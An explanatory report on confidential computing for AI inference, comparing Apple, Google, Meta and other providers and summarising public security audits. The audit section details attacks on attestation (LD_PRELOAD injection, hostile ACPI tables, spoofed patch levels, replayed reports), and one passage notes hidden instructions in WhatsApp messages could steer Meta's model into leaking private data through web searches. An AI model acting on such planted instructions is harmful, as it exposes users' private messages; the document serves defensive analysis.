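Apple built its 2024 system around chips it designs itself. Most companies that want to protect prompts have to use general-purpose servers, which typically pair Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA graphics chips. All three manufacturers sell chips with a confidential mode, and in June 2026 Apple announced that it would also use some of these chips, in Google's data centres.

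### How a processor shuts out its own host

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) run confidential virtual machines. Both encrypt the machines' memory and strictly control who can change it.

When a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor gives it a random key that the host never has. An encryption engine in the memory controller (the part of the processor that reads and writes the memory chips) uses this key to encrypt whatever the virtual machine stores in memory and decrypt it when the machine reads it back (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025). A hypervisor that copied the memory holding the cardiologist's letter would get only scrambled data.

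Encryption alone would still let the host tamper with the virtual machine. The hypervisor hands out memory in small blocks called pages, so it could save an encrypted page and put it back later. If the page held a setting that turned on logging for a test, and the software had since turned logging off, the host could turn it on again by restoring the old page, without being able to read it. AMD's first versions had this weakness. Secure Nested Paging fixes it with a table that records which virtual machine owns each page, and the processor blocks anyone else from writing to that page. In TDX, a small program signed by Intel sits between the hypervisor and the virtual machine and manages the protected memory.

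Both technologies also produce the signed measurement that remote attestation needs, with Intel or AMD as the root of trust.

The protection covers only the processor and its memory. Anything the virtual machine sends to a disk or network card must pass through memory that the host can read, so the virtual machine's software encrypts it first. This works well for devices that only store or carry data, but a graphics chip has to compute on the letter, so it needs the plaintext.

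### Bringing the graphics chip inside

NVIDIA introduced its confidential mode with the Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation. It only works alongside a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the company's white paper, describe roughly this sequence:

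1. As the GPU starts, it checks that NVIDIA has signed its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip.
2. The GPU and the NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine agree on a secret key. They use a method that lets two parties derive the same key while an eavesdropper who sees every message cannot.
3. The GPU produces an attestation report, signed with a key that traces back to an identity NVIDIA fixed in the chip during manufacture. The GPU accepts work only after this report passes its checks.
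4. The virtual machine encrypts the letter's tokens and places them in a *bounce buffer*, an area of memory that the host can see.
5. The GPU copies the encrypted tokens into a protected region of its own memory, decrypts them and runs the model. It sends its results back the same way.

The host can access the bounce buffer but cannot read the data in it. Each message carries a cryptographic tag that reveals any change. The two sides also count their messages, so the GPU rejects any old message the host resends.

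Confidential mode also closes some less obvious routes. It disables the GPU's debugging port and its performance counters, because detailed timings could reveal what a program is doing. Servers usually have a separate management chip that lets technicians control the machine remotely. In confidential mode, that chip can obtain only basic information about the GPU's health.

Outsiders have trouble checking NVIDIA's side of this because most of the firmware is closed, although the company has published the code of some drivers and attestation tools. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University had to reconstruct the system by intercepting messages between the driver and an H100. NVIDIA engineers had said in a conference talk that one of the chip's security processors handles attestation, but the company's patents assign it to another, and the researchers could not establish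 exactly how the work is divided. The choice of processor makes no difference to security, they note, because both are inside the protected boundary, but their difficulty in finding out shows how much users have to trust the manufacturer.

### What stays unencrypted on Hopper and Blackwell

A large model does not fit on one GPU, so providers split it across several, which exchange intermediate results over fast links called NVLink. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs do not encrypt these links, but their multi-GPU mode gives all eight GPUs in a server, and the switches between them, to a single virtual machine. This keeps other customers off the links, so the main remaining danger is that somebody taps them physically.

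Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs. The white paper described this in August 2025, but NVIDIA (2025), in release notes from the same month, still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, were running models across eight Blackwell B200 GPUs with the links encrypted. They measured a slowdown of about 1% to 3% on well-configured servers.

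Sources disagree about whether Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. Both Blackwell and the earlier Hopper generation use high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same sealed package as the processor. On Hopper, data in this memory is in plaintext, protected by rules about which parts of the chip can read it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell added encryption of this memory, but its researchers could not test a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode because no cloud company offered one at the time. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that the memory is unencrypted on both generations because encrypting it would slow down every access.

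NVIDIA's documents fit the second account better. The white paper presents encrypted links as the change in Blackwell's multi-GPU mode and makes no similar claim for on-package memory. The release notes mention encrypted memory for one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, but its memory chips are outside the package, where an attacker could reach the wiring more easily. Data in a B200's memory is therefore probably in plaintext.

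An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside to read the data, which Gu, Valdez and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats its confidential mode is meant to stop.

### Why Apple went to Google

Apple announced the expansion to Google Cloud at its developers' conference on June 8, 2026, along with a new generation of models it had built with Google using the technology behind Gemini. Google Cloud handles the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and requests in which the model operates other software. Apple's own servers still handle other requests.

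AFM Cloud Pro is the most capable of the new models. Apple's vice president of AI described its quality as "similar" to that of Google's leading Gemini models, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, reports that the rebuilt Siri uses a model with 1.2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), running on B200 GPUs.

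If that figure is right, the changes in Blackwell matter a good deal. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, the model would take up 600 gigabytes. A B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the model would need at least four GPUs, not counting space for users' requests. On Hopper, intermediate results computed from the letter would have crossed the links between GPUs unencrypted.

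Apple's new servers combine these GPUs with Intel processors running TDX and with Titan, a security chip that Google designs. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes Titan as the root of trust for Google's own hardware, which helps ensure that each machine starts with the right software.

### What Apple added to the standard protections

In ordinary confidential computing, the customer does not need to trust the host's software, because the hardware stops it from reading the virtual machine's memory. Apple chose not to rely on this, because a hypervisor may still learn something from a side channel, such as the timing of the virtual machine's memory accesses. Apple therefore includes the host's software in the trusted computing base, along with everything from the firmware to the application. All of it has to meet the same rules on public inspection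 and engineers' access as the software that handles the letter.

To make that possible, Apple and Google wrote an open-source host layer for these servers. Apple has released only part of the source code for its own nodes, so this goes further, but researchers will still need reproducible builds to check that the published code matches the running software. Apple has also committed to publishing "all binaries", which may be difficult because most of NVIDIA's GPU firmware is proprietary.

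Apple also keeps a *hardware ledger*, an append-only record of every Google Cloud machine that belongs to Private Cloud Compute, to guard against an attacker secretly adding a machine to the fleet. Without a ledger, a server with genuine chips and a stolen signing key might pass attestation from anywhere. If the system accepts only machines on the ledger, the attacker would also have to get the server listed, and could not secretly remove the entry afterwards.

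A ledger shows which machines belong to the fleet, but it can't show whether somebody has opened one since it was listed. Apple inspects its own servers when they arrive at the data centre, but its June announcement didn't describe an equivalent inspection in Google's buildings.

Apple also added a defense against forged attestations. For any component that could leak user data if an attacker took it over, the software's attestation must trace back to at least two *independent roots of trust* from different vendors. For example, an attacker who extracted a signing key from an Intel processor could use it to forge a statement that their machine runs approved software. If Apple also requires a matching statement rooted in Google's Titan chip, the forgery fails unless the attacker defeats that chip too. Apple has not said which vendors it pairs for which component.

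The two roots of trust may be less independent than the two companies, because both chips sit in the same building, and possibly in the same server. A person with the time and tools to attack one might also be able to attack the other. The second root also doesn't protect against a flaw in TDX itself, since a genuine server with the flaw would pass both checks and still leak data. Apple's control over the host software helps, because an attacker would have to run unapproved code on the host to exploit the flaw from there.

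Apple also limits the damage from a successful attack on the software that answers requests. A separate process handles raw network data, since an attacker can put anything in it. The software that runs the model restarts frequently, which removes an intruder who depends on staying in its memory. The private keys that decrypt users' requests are in a second confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. An intruder in the main machine might see the requests passing through it, but could not copy the keys to decrypt other intercepted traffic later. On Apple's own nodes, the Secure Enclave protects these keys.

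Finally, Apple alone approves the software, so Google cannot install a modified version and have iPhones accept it.

### What Apple promised and what it has delivered

Apple presented the technical detail it had promised at the Confidential Computing Summit in June. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, introduced a scale there for judging cloud AI systems, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). Systems at level 0 rely mainly on policy. Level 1 requires a sealed environment that outsiders can audit, and level 2 adds public verification, anonymous requests and non-targetability. Level 3 also requires defences against sophisticated side channels and supply-chain tampering. The scale is a useful checklist, but Apple drew it up, and the top level matches the system Apple had just built.

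Apple said in June that the Google Cloud servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over a summer preview period, but it did not list which protections would be missing at the start. By early July, features in released apps were already sending data to Google Cloud, so some users' requests may have gone to servers without the full set.

Apple also promised an updated Security Guide "later this year". The July revision has no chapter on Google Cloud, TDX, NVIDIA or the hardware ledger, according to the contents list in ConductAtlas, and the list doesn't show whether the phase-in is complete. ConductAtlas captured the Guide again on August 14 and had recorded no further change by October 21. Apple has until the end of December and may have updated the Guide since then.

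Apple said it would publish the Google Cloud software for inspection and give researchers access to live servers in a research mode through its bug bounty programme. Live access would fill a gap, because the research tools for Apple's own nodes only simulate the graphics chip. Outsiders have published no study of the Google Cloud version comparable to those of Apple's original system, so the evidence for it comes almost entirely from announcements by Apple and its suppliers.

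### The Google Cloud notice and outside apps

In early July 2026, users began to see a notice asking for permission before certain features sent their data to Google Cloud. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (2026) reported that the notice appeared in iOS 26 when people used AI to generate shapes in Apple's office apps, and in the test version of iOS 27, where it also appeared in Freeform, Apple's whiteboard app.

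Apple tells users less about its own servers, since the phone chooses between the device and Apple's cloud without asking. The notice lets people who distrust Google refuse, but it does not specify where a request runs after they agree. That matters to organisations such as hospitals that may have to keep records in one country. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer asked how to verify where Apple had processed a given request, and whether apps could rely on data staying in one region. Apple had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions it uses, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026).

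Outside developers can now send requests to Private Cloud Compute through Foundation Models, Apple's toolkit for adding AI to apps. Access is free for developers who meet certain conditions, including having fewer than 2 million downloads. The service works only on devices that support Apple Intelligence, according to Wombatech's *Foundation Models on Private Cloud Compute*. An app's code treats Apple's cloud model like any other model in the toolkit, so a developer could replace it with another company's model without changing much else. Users therefore can't assume that every AI feature built with the toolkit has Apple's protections.

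### The critics and Apple's reply

Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, argued that Apple moved to Google Cloud because it needed Google's models and computing power, and called the design "the engineering solution to a business dependency problem". His account is plausible, and Apple itself gives the new models as the reason for the expansion. But a system built for commercial reasons can still be sound, so his criticism is more relevant to how far to trust Apple's unverified promises than to the quality of the design.

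Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, responded to general concerns about Google by saying that Apple uses none of the models that Google offers its own customers. He also said that requests are never stored and are "never accessible to anyone". Whose model answers a request has little to do with who can read it. His claims about storage and access depend on the protections described above, and on Apple having finished installing them.

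NVIDIA has made a similarly broad claim to the public, that with its confidential mode "no one, not even the system's builders, can look at their data". The claim in its own white paper is narrower and excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Researchers have carried out such attacks on confidential hardware in the laboratory.

Sandhu also asked what would happen if a government ordered Google to hand over data, since Apple has fought such demands in court and Google has a different history. If the design works, Google could hand over encrypted traffic and disks, but not a readable copy of the letter. An order to alter the host software would not expose the letter either, unless Apple approved the altered version, which would then be open to public inspection.

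An order for physical access would be harder to resist. Google controls the buildings, so it could let investigators reach a server and its chips without changing any software. Target diffusion would make it hard for investigators to pick a server that was about to receive a particular person's request. They could still try to read whatever requests reached the server they had, and Apple might not know that anyone had touched it.

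## Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing

Google hosts part of Apple's service in its data centres and also runs its own private service, Private AI Compute. Meta runs one for WhatsApp called Private Processing. Both companies set themselves much the same requirements as Apple. Google builds nearly everything itself, while Meta buys its chips from AMD and NVIDIA and has other companies run its relay and keep its log. As with Apple, most of the evidence comes from what the companies have published about their own designs.

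### Google's front end and AI chips

Google introduced Private AI Compute on November 11, 2025. Yagnik (2025), its vice president for AI research, promised in *Private AI Compute* that no one but the user, "not even Google", would be able to access sensitive data. The first features to use it, both on Google's Pixel phones, were Magic Cue, which makes suggestions as people use the phone, and a recorder app that summarises transcripts.

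In Apple's original design, the node that decrypts a request also runs the model. Google splits the work between two kinds of machine. A request first reaches a front-end server, which runs in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. It then goes to servers that run Gemini on TPUs (Tensor Processing Units), Google's own AI chips.

Google's technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), describes the TPU servers as a "hardened TPU platform" rather than a trusted execution environment (TEE), with privacy and security properties "comparable to a typical TEE". Google's Titan chip anchors each machine's attestation, only approved programs can run, and nobody can open a command line on the machine. These are sensible restrictions, but the comparison with a TEE is Google's own judgement.

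In November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, which adds confidential computing to the hardware for organisations such as banks and health services (Williams, 2026, *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security*). It uses the same silicon as an existing training chip, and Google says the protection barely slows the chip. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* describes it as Google's first confidential TPU and reports that it relies on AMD processors in the host machines. If it is the first, Google's 2025 Private AI Compute platform probably depended more on restricting the software around the chip than on shielding the chip itself.

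### How trust passes from server to server

Apple's phones originally checked every node that might open a request, and Apple only later let nodes check one another. Google's system has used transitive trust from the start. The phone checks the front-end server and opens an encrypted connection to it. That server opens encrypted connections to the others, and at each step the two machines check each other's credentials. A server receives credentials only if its attestation matches reference values that Google holds internally.

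The phone's check also depends on Google's internal systems. After a server passes attestation, Google issues it a secret key, and phones connect only to servers that can prove they have that key. In the simple example from the first section, the phone itself looked up the server's measurement. Here, an insider who could make Google's key service approve an altered server might get phones to accept it, so that service is part of the trusted computing base.

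Like Apple, Google uses third-party relays and anonymous tokens, although the timing flaw that auditors found in its relay could unmask users under certain conditions. Google also collects some usage statistics for features that need them. Open-source software inside a TEE processes the individual records, and only anonymous totals leave it. One way to anonymize the totals is *differential privacy*, which adds enough random noise that no single person's data noticeably changes the result.

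### What outsiders could check, and what changed in September 2026

At launch, Google published the fingerprints of its server programs in a ledger before those programs handled any traffic. Pixel owners could check their phone's network log to see when the phone had used the service. But Google did not publish the programs themselves, and relied on outside auditors to examine them. NCC Group, a security firm, assessed the system between April and September 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025).

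Outsiders also could not inspect the attestation evidence that phones and servers exchanged, so they had no way to confirm that the programs in the ledger were the ones running. Google acknowledged this in the brief and planned to let experts inspect the evidence to reduce the threat of "undiscoverable modification of the system". It also planned to extend its bug bounty programme to the service.

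In September 2026 Google published a revised brief, another audit report and a tamper-proof public record of its server software (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory*). Phones and other devices will be able to check that the software is authentic and unaltered before they send any data. This is much closer to Apple's scheme. If devices compare servers with a public record, Google can't approve an altered program through its internal key service without leaving evidence.

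Apple also publishes its software images, so researchers can examine what the recorded programs do. In 2025 Google promised only "expanded support" for inspecting code and binaries, which could range from offering a public download to hiring another auditor.

### A memory for a service that promised to forget

Private AI Compute used to erase everything when a task ended. On September 23, 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced a lasting memory that would work across a user's devices. An assistant that forgets cannot pick up where it left off, and Google argues that a saved list of facts and preferences does not give it enough context. Pogorelec reports that Google's examples, such as viewing assembly instructions through smart glasses and opening them later on a laptop, illustrate what the design could do and are not yet available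 as products.

Suppose that in March a user asks about a cardiologist's letter, and in June asks from a laptop whether a new painkiller is safe with the drugs the letter lists. Google's servers hold an encrypted database for this user, and only the user's devices hold the keys. The laptop opens an encrypted channel to the enclave (the protected part of the server) and presumably sends the enclave the key or one derived from it. The enclave decrypts the stored context in isolated memory, the model answers, and the enclave adds anything new and encrypts the database again.

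This weakens the stateless promise, and the encryption does not fully make up for it. Under the old rule, an attacker who captured a server in June could not get the March letter from it, because the server had no copy. With a memory, the same attacker could read whatever past context the enclave decrypts for the June question. The amount exposed depends on whether the enclave decrypts the whole database or only the relevant part.

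The stored copy also creates a long-term risk, because someone could copy the encrypted database now and steal the key from an old phone years later. The user's devices must also have a way to share the key so that the memory is available on all of them. A user who loses every device will either lose the memory or need a recovery method, and password resets and recovery codes are common weak points in other encrypted services.

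The arrangement still protects privacy much better than ordinary chat history does. A court could order Google to preserve the database, as the New York court ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats, but if the design works, Google could hand over only encrypted data. Investigators who had the user's unlocked phone would have a better chance of reading the data.

### Meta's reliance on other companies

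WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, and summarising them on a server would ordinarily break that protection. In April 2025, Meta first described Private Processing as a way to offer such features without reading the messages. Its white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), gave the details that June and was last updated on October 20, 2026. The features are optional, and nothing goes to the servers unless the user acts. A user who summarises a group chat also sends other people's messages, and those people can use a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy to keep the chat out of AI features.

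The servers are confidential virtual machines on AMD processors, connected to NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The WhatsApp app includes AMD's root key, so the chain of trust begins with AMD rather than Meta. This partly addresses the objection that Trail of Bits raised to Apple's control of its own chain. Meta would need AMD's help, or a flaw in AMD's chips, to forge an attestation. Meta's threat model excludes collusion with its hardware suppliers. Meta also acknowledges the gaps in encryption on Hopper chips such as the H100 and says it is evaluating newer hardware such as Blackwell.

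For each new connection, the phone also sends the server a random number that must appear in the signed attestation report, so a dishonest operator can't reuse an honest server's old report.

### Cloudflare's log

The phone then checks that Cloudflare has signed the fingerprint of each piece of software. Apple and Google publish their own logs, but Meta submits its fingerprints to Cloudflare, which timestamps, numbers and signs each one. Meta therefore cannot add an entry by itself.

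Cloudflare's log is simpler than most transparency logs, however. Many logs use a *Merkle tree*, which combines the fingerprints of all the entries into one short value, so that others can notice if an old entry is altered because the value changes. Meta states in a footnote that this one does not. Anyone can fetch entries from Cloudflare, but they have to trust Cloudflare not to rewrite them. Cloudflare has no obvious reason to falsify records for Meta, but the rest of the design tries to avoid relying on a company's conduct.

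Meta can also withdraw software it has approved. Each approval expires after weeks for the basic system image and after months for a model. A new list of withdrawn versions comes out every three hours, and each copy is valid for 24 hours. A dishonest host that kept showing phones an old copy could therefore hide a withdrawal for at most a day.

Expiry dates work only if the host can't turn back the server's clock. The server gets its starting time from an authenticated time service and then counts forward with a timer that the hypervisor cannot influence. It also compares its own time with the phone's and uses the later one.

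### When Meta can see the user's address

Fastly, one of Apple's relay companies, runs the relay between the phone and Meta. It also distributes the public keys that phones use for the relay and for anonymous credentials, so that Meta cannot give one person a unique key and identify them by it.

Apple's phones encrypt each request for a set of nodes, whereas in Meta's system a load balancer picks a single server without knowing who the user is. For some features, the phone then stops using the relay and sends its encrypted requests straight to that server through Meta's network, so Meta may see the user's IP address. Meta still cannot read the requests, but it could learn when somebody at that address used the feature.

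Meta says that random server selection, a minimum number of servers to choose from, and strict limits on retries keep it from steering such a user to a particular server. The retry limits presumably matter because an operator could otherwise keep dropping the connection until the phone reached a server the operator had compromised.

Meta also tries to hide traffic patterns inside its own network. Some models in the system classify what users write, and the size of the messages sent to a classifier could help reveal its result even when the messages are encrypted. Meta says it designed the system so that its staff cannot observe those sizes.

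### Private prompts and web searches

Meta releases its server programs, its withdrawal lists and the identities of its authorised machines to "eligible researchers", whereas anyone can download Apple's software images. Meta keeps its models and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) private. Their fingerprints still go into the log, so a researcher could tell that Meta had changed a prompt but couldn't read the new one.

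Web searches in Meta's Private Processing deliberately send data out of the enclave. When a question needs recent information, the model writes a search query and sends it in plaintext to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to an outside search engine. Each query can have at most 100 characters, and each prompt can trigger at most five queries. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the queries, and users can switch searching off.

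The limits prevent a whole letter from leaving, but 500 characters is enough for much of it. A query such as "apixaban dose atrial fibrillation Margaret Doyle born 1951" has fewer than 60 characters and identifies an (invented) patient and her illness. Meta says it built the model and the prompts to send as little as possible. Outsiders can't check the prompts, so they have to judge by the queries the model sends.

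WhatsApp users can see each query in the app, which is a useful safeguard, although they see it only after it has been sent. WhatsApp also offers an exportable transparency report, off by default, that lists the user's requests, the messages sent, the replies, the attestation evidence and Cloudflare's signature. Researchers can use it to check what the app sent. Google's network log on Pixel phones shows only that the phone used the service.

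In its list of threats, Meta says that hidden instructions in a message cannot expose data to outside parties, because features built on Private Processing share data with nobody else. This seems to conflict with its chapter on web search, where Meta cites the risk of such instructions as one reason for limiting the number of queries. A malicious message might get the model to search for something private, though the attacker would still need some way to see the query.

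### Incognito Chat

On May 13, 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which uses Private Processing for conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. According to PPC Land (2026), the rollout was to take several months, and a later feature called Side Chat would give private help during a WhatsApp conversation. Meta does not save incognito conversations, and they disappear by default.

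Meta said that other companies can still "see the questions coming in and the answers going out" in their incognito modes. That criticism is fair for any mode that only stops saving chats. But Meta uses ordinary conversations with Meta AI to choose advertisements, so people who want privacy have to notice which mode they are in.

Incognito Chat also has to keep track of a conversation from one message to the next. Google's planned memory would do this with an encrypted database on its servers. In Meta's system, the phone stores the conversation and resends all of it with every message. The enclave still sees the whole history, so a compromised server would learn as much about that chat as it would in Google's design, but nothing remains on Meta's side between messages. Each request gets longer as the chat grows, and another device can't continue the chat unless the phone shares it.

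### OpenAI, Anthropic and other services for businesses

On November 25, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had begun testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. It runs OpenAI's models on attested confidential hardware, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's enterprise offering, Private Intelligence, combines Private Inference with zero data retention with Private Safety Processing. Private Safety Processing protects stored conversations, and Private Inference is meant to protect data while the model is answering. Private Inference is in alpha, the earliest stage of customer testing, and OpenAI has not published a price.

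Anthropic has published a white paper on confidential inference in trusted virtual machines, but the scheme it has brought to customers, EFS, protects stored data. Under EFS, announced in September 2026, business customers keep their data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, and automated warnings of misuse go straight to the customer without Anthropic's staff reading anything. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, reports that Anthropic does not charge for EFS and was releasing it in stages, aiming to make it available to all business customers later in the autumn. The article describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as moving from promises to architecture that prevents them from seeing data. That description fits OpenAI's Private Inference better than EFS, which covers only stored data.

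In September 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, which gives each business its own installation of a model. Cohere plans to release all the software that serves the model as open source, so that auditors can check that the software does not log or leak data, according to Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*. In 2024, Microsoft previewed confidential inferencing on its Azure cloud for the speech-recognition model Whisper. It also rents out confidential Azure machines on which other companies can build their own services.

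One of those companies is sol pbc, which makes a journal app. Users whose computers are too old to run its small model can pay to run it on confidential hardware in Azure. According to *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), the app checks signed evidence from the AMD processor and the NVIDIA GPU, along with a record of what the machine loaded at startup. If any check fails, the app sends nothing. The approved values are part of the open-source app, so the company can't change them without sending everyone a new version. This works for a small service with one model, but it would be awkward for Meta, which updates its system image every week.

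### Small providers that sell sealed hardware

Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, which sell private inference as their main attraction, are a tiny part of the market. According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), providers that use TEEs handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processes each day. All three companies have had trouble recently, and in each case the weakness was in the software or how the provider had set it up, not in the chips.

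Phala was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed after the planted-secret test. An intruder got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE, and the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. Miller concludes that the TEE should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day but has sent none since November 11.

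At NEAR AI, the flaw was inside the protected machine. SGLang, the open-source program that served its models, had an administrative function that could run code contained in incoming data. NEAR AI had never set the password meant to protect this function, and a second bug, in NEAR AI's own software, let outside requests reach it. Attestation would not have revealed the problem, because the machine was running the software that NEAR AI had approved.

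Venice encrypts the user's prompt to the protected machine, but the key for encrypting the reply is sent outside that encryption, and Venice's server rewrites that key on every request. A Venice insider, or someone who broke into that server, could substitute their own key and read the replies. If the user had asked for a summary of the cardiologist's letter, the reply would reveal most of what the letter said.

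### The main designs compared

| System | Hardware | Who holds the log | What outsiders can inspect | What may be stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, own data centres | Apple's chips, with a Secure Enclave | Apple | Software images of every release, within 90 days; some source code; a simulated server for research | Nothing after the request, except limited data carried between turns of an agent conversation |
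| Apple on Google Cloud | Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan chip | Apple, with a separate ledger of machines | Open-source host software; Apple has also promised all binaries and access to live servers in a research mode | Same rules as in Apple's own data centres |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD processors, Google's TPUs and Titan chip | Google | Fingerprints of server programs and audit results; more access to code promised | Nothing after the session at launch; planned memory would keep encrypted context, with keys on the user's devices |
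| Meta Private Processing | AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs | Cloudflare | Programs, withdrawal lists and machine identities, for eligible researchers; models and system prompts stay private | No messages after the session; the phone keeps the conversation, but search queries go to outside companies |

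## What security auditors found

Before launching their private services, Meta and Google paid outside security firms to look for ways to break them, and the results are public. The auditors could read source code that the public cannot see, and one team attacked working servers.

Trail of Bits, which commented on Apple's design in 2024, reviewed WhatsApp's system in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025). NCC Group reviewed WhatsApp's message summaries in *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025). It also reviewed Google's Private AI Compute in *Public Report* (2025), released the day Google announced the service.

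| | Trail of Bits on WhatsApp | NCC Group on WhatsApp summaries | NCC Group on Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | February 3–28, 2025, with checks of the fixes in April and May | First half of 2025 | April to September 2025 |
| Effort | Six consultants, 12 engineer-weeks (about 60 working days) | 115 person-days | Ten consultants, 100 person-days |
| Assumed attacker | Mainly Meta insiders with physical access to the servers | Meta, including staff with administrator rights or physical access | A rogue Google administrator; for the relay, Google as a whole |
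| Outside the scope | Physical attacks, Fastly's relay, Cloudflare's log, AMD and NVIDIA firmware | Partners' and chip makers' services, outside software libraries | The AMD-based confidential computing platform, phone apps |
| Findings | 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 21 in all | 3 medium, 4 low, 4 informational |
| Outcome | 16 fixed, 4 partly fixed, 8 left open | 16 fixed; the other 5 were low or informational | Google was still working on fixes |

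An "informational" finding poses no immediate threat.

### Four flaws that attestation did not reveal

Hess and colleagues had Meta's source code, internal documents and working servers, which they tested with modified hypervisors. They found no sign that Meta could read users' data during processing or keep it afterwards. But they found ways for a malicious insider to get at messages while the phone's attestation check still passed. Meta presents attestation as its guarantee of which code is running. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, published in April 2026, explains four of these flaws.

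One flaw was in settings that the server loaded after the processor had taken a fingerprint of the approved software. When a confidential virtual machine started, the host gave it a disk of configuration files, one of which set *environment variables*, named values that programs read as they start. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD can make a program load extra code before it runs. An engineer with access to the host could have put malicious code on the disk, disguised as a transparency proof, and pointed LD_PRELOAD at it. The code could then have copied users' messages into the logs. The attestation would still have been valid, because the fingerprint did not cover the disk.

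Meta now accepts only a fixed list of variables, whose values can contain only letters, digits, dots, dashes and underscores. Without a slash, a value can't give the path to a file in another folder. The fingerprint still doesn't cover the settings, but they can no longer point to hostile code. Selmanaj's attack on Apple's nodes used a similar gap.

The second flaw involved ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies these tables. They can contain small programs for setting up a device, which the operating system runs as it starts. Hess and colleagues wrote a table for a nonexistent device, with a setup program that wrote a marker value to a chosen place in memory. When they started the virtual machine, the marker was there. A hostile host could have used the same method to read users' messages. Memory encryption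 would not have prevented this, because the confidential machine itself would have been running the program.

The fingerprint covered the memory the machine started with, which did not include the tables. Meta's new startup program compares the tables with an expected value, which is now part of the fingerprint. If the host swaps the tables, the comparison fails. If the host also changes the expected value, the fingerprint changes and the phone does not connect.

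The third flaw was in how WhatsApp checked for security updates. AMD regularly fixes weaknesses in the firmware that signs attestation reports, and WhatsApp refused to use servers whose firmware was too old. But WhatsApp took the patch level from the report, which the firmware writes. If WhatsApp required level 8 and attackers knew how to break level 3 (both numbers are invented), an attacker could run altered level 3 firmware that wrote "8" in its reports. The signature would be valid because it came from a genuine AMD chip.

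The attacker could not fake the signing key, though. An AMD chip has a different key for each patch level, and firmware at level 3 cannot obtain the key for level 8. AMD's certificate for each key includes the key's patch level. WhatsApp now compares that level with the one in the report, so it would refuse to connect if the report listed 8 and the certificate listed 3.

The fourth flaw allowed an attacker to reuse an old attestation report. WhatsApp checked that a server's report was genuine, but not that it was new. Each report certified one public key, so anyone who stole the matching private key could send the same report to any number of phones. Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer might buy an ordinary AMD processor, run Meta's genuine software on it in a private workshop and extract the private key with a physical attack. A computer inside Meta's network could then use the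 key and the report to pose as the real server, read each message and pass it on, so that the user would still get a summary. Extracting the key once would have given the engineer lasting access.

The random number that WhatsApp now sends with each connection closes this gap, because an old report cannot contain it. Someone who had stolen a chip's signing key could still sign a fresh report each time. Such keys, taken from compromised AMD processors, are freely available online, and WhatsApp did not check whether a chip belonged to Meta.

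Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in Cloudflare's log. Hess and colleagues consider this only a partial fix, because Meta records whatever chip it finds when it first enrols a machine. The log would help expose a later swap, but it can't show that the original chip was sound.

Trail of Bits attributes these mistakes to how the system was built rather than to the idea of protected hardware, and expects other companies to repeat them. It thinks Meta could have caught many of the flaws by testing what happens when a component misbehaves. For example, one program checked that private files, such as the model, matched the transparency log. When the auditors altered a file, the program failed with an error, but the main service started anyway. Meta has fixed this too.

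### What Meta left open

Meta has only partly fixed two of the eight high-severity findings, one about machine identities and one about how hard it is for outsiders to check Meta's software. Trail of Bits is therefore a little generous in writing that Meta has patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. The eight findings left open were all rated low-severity or informational.

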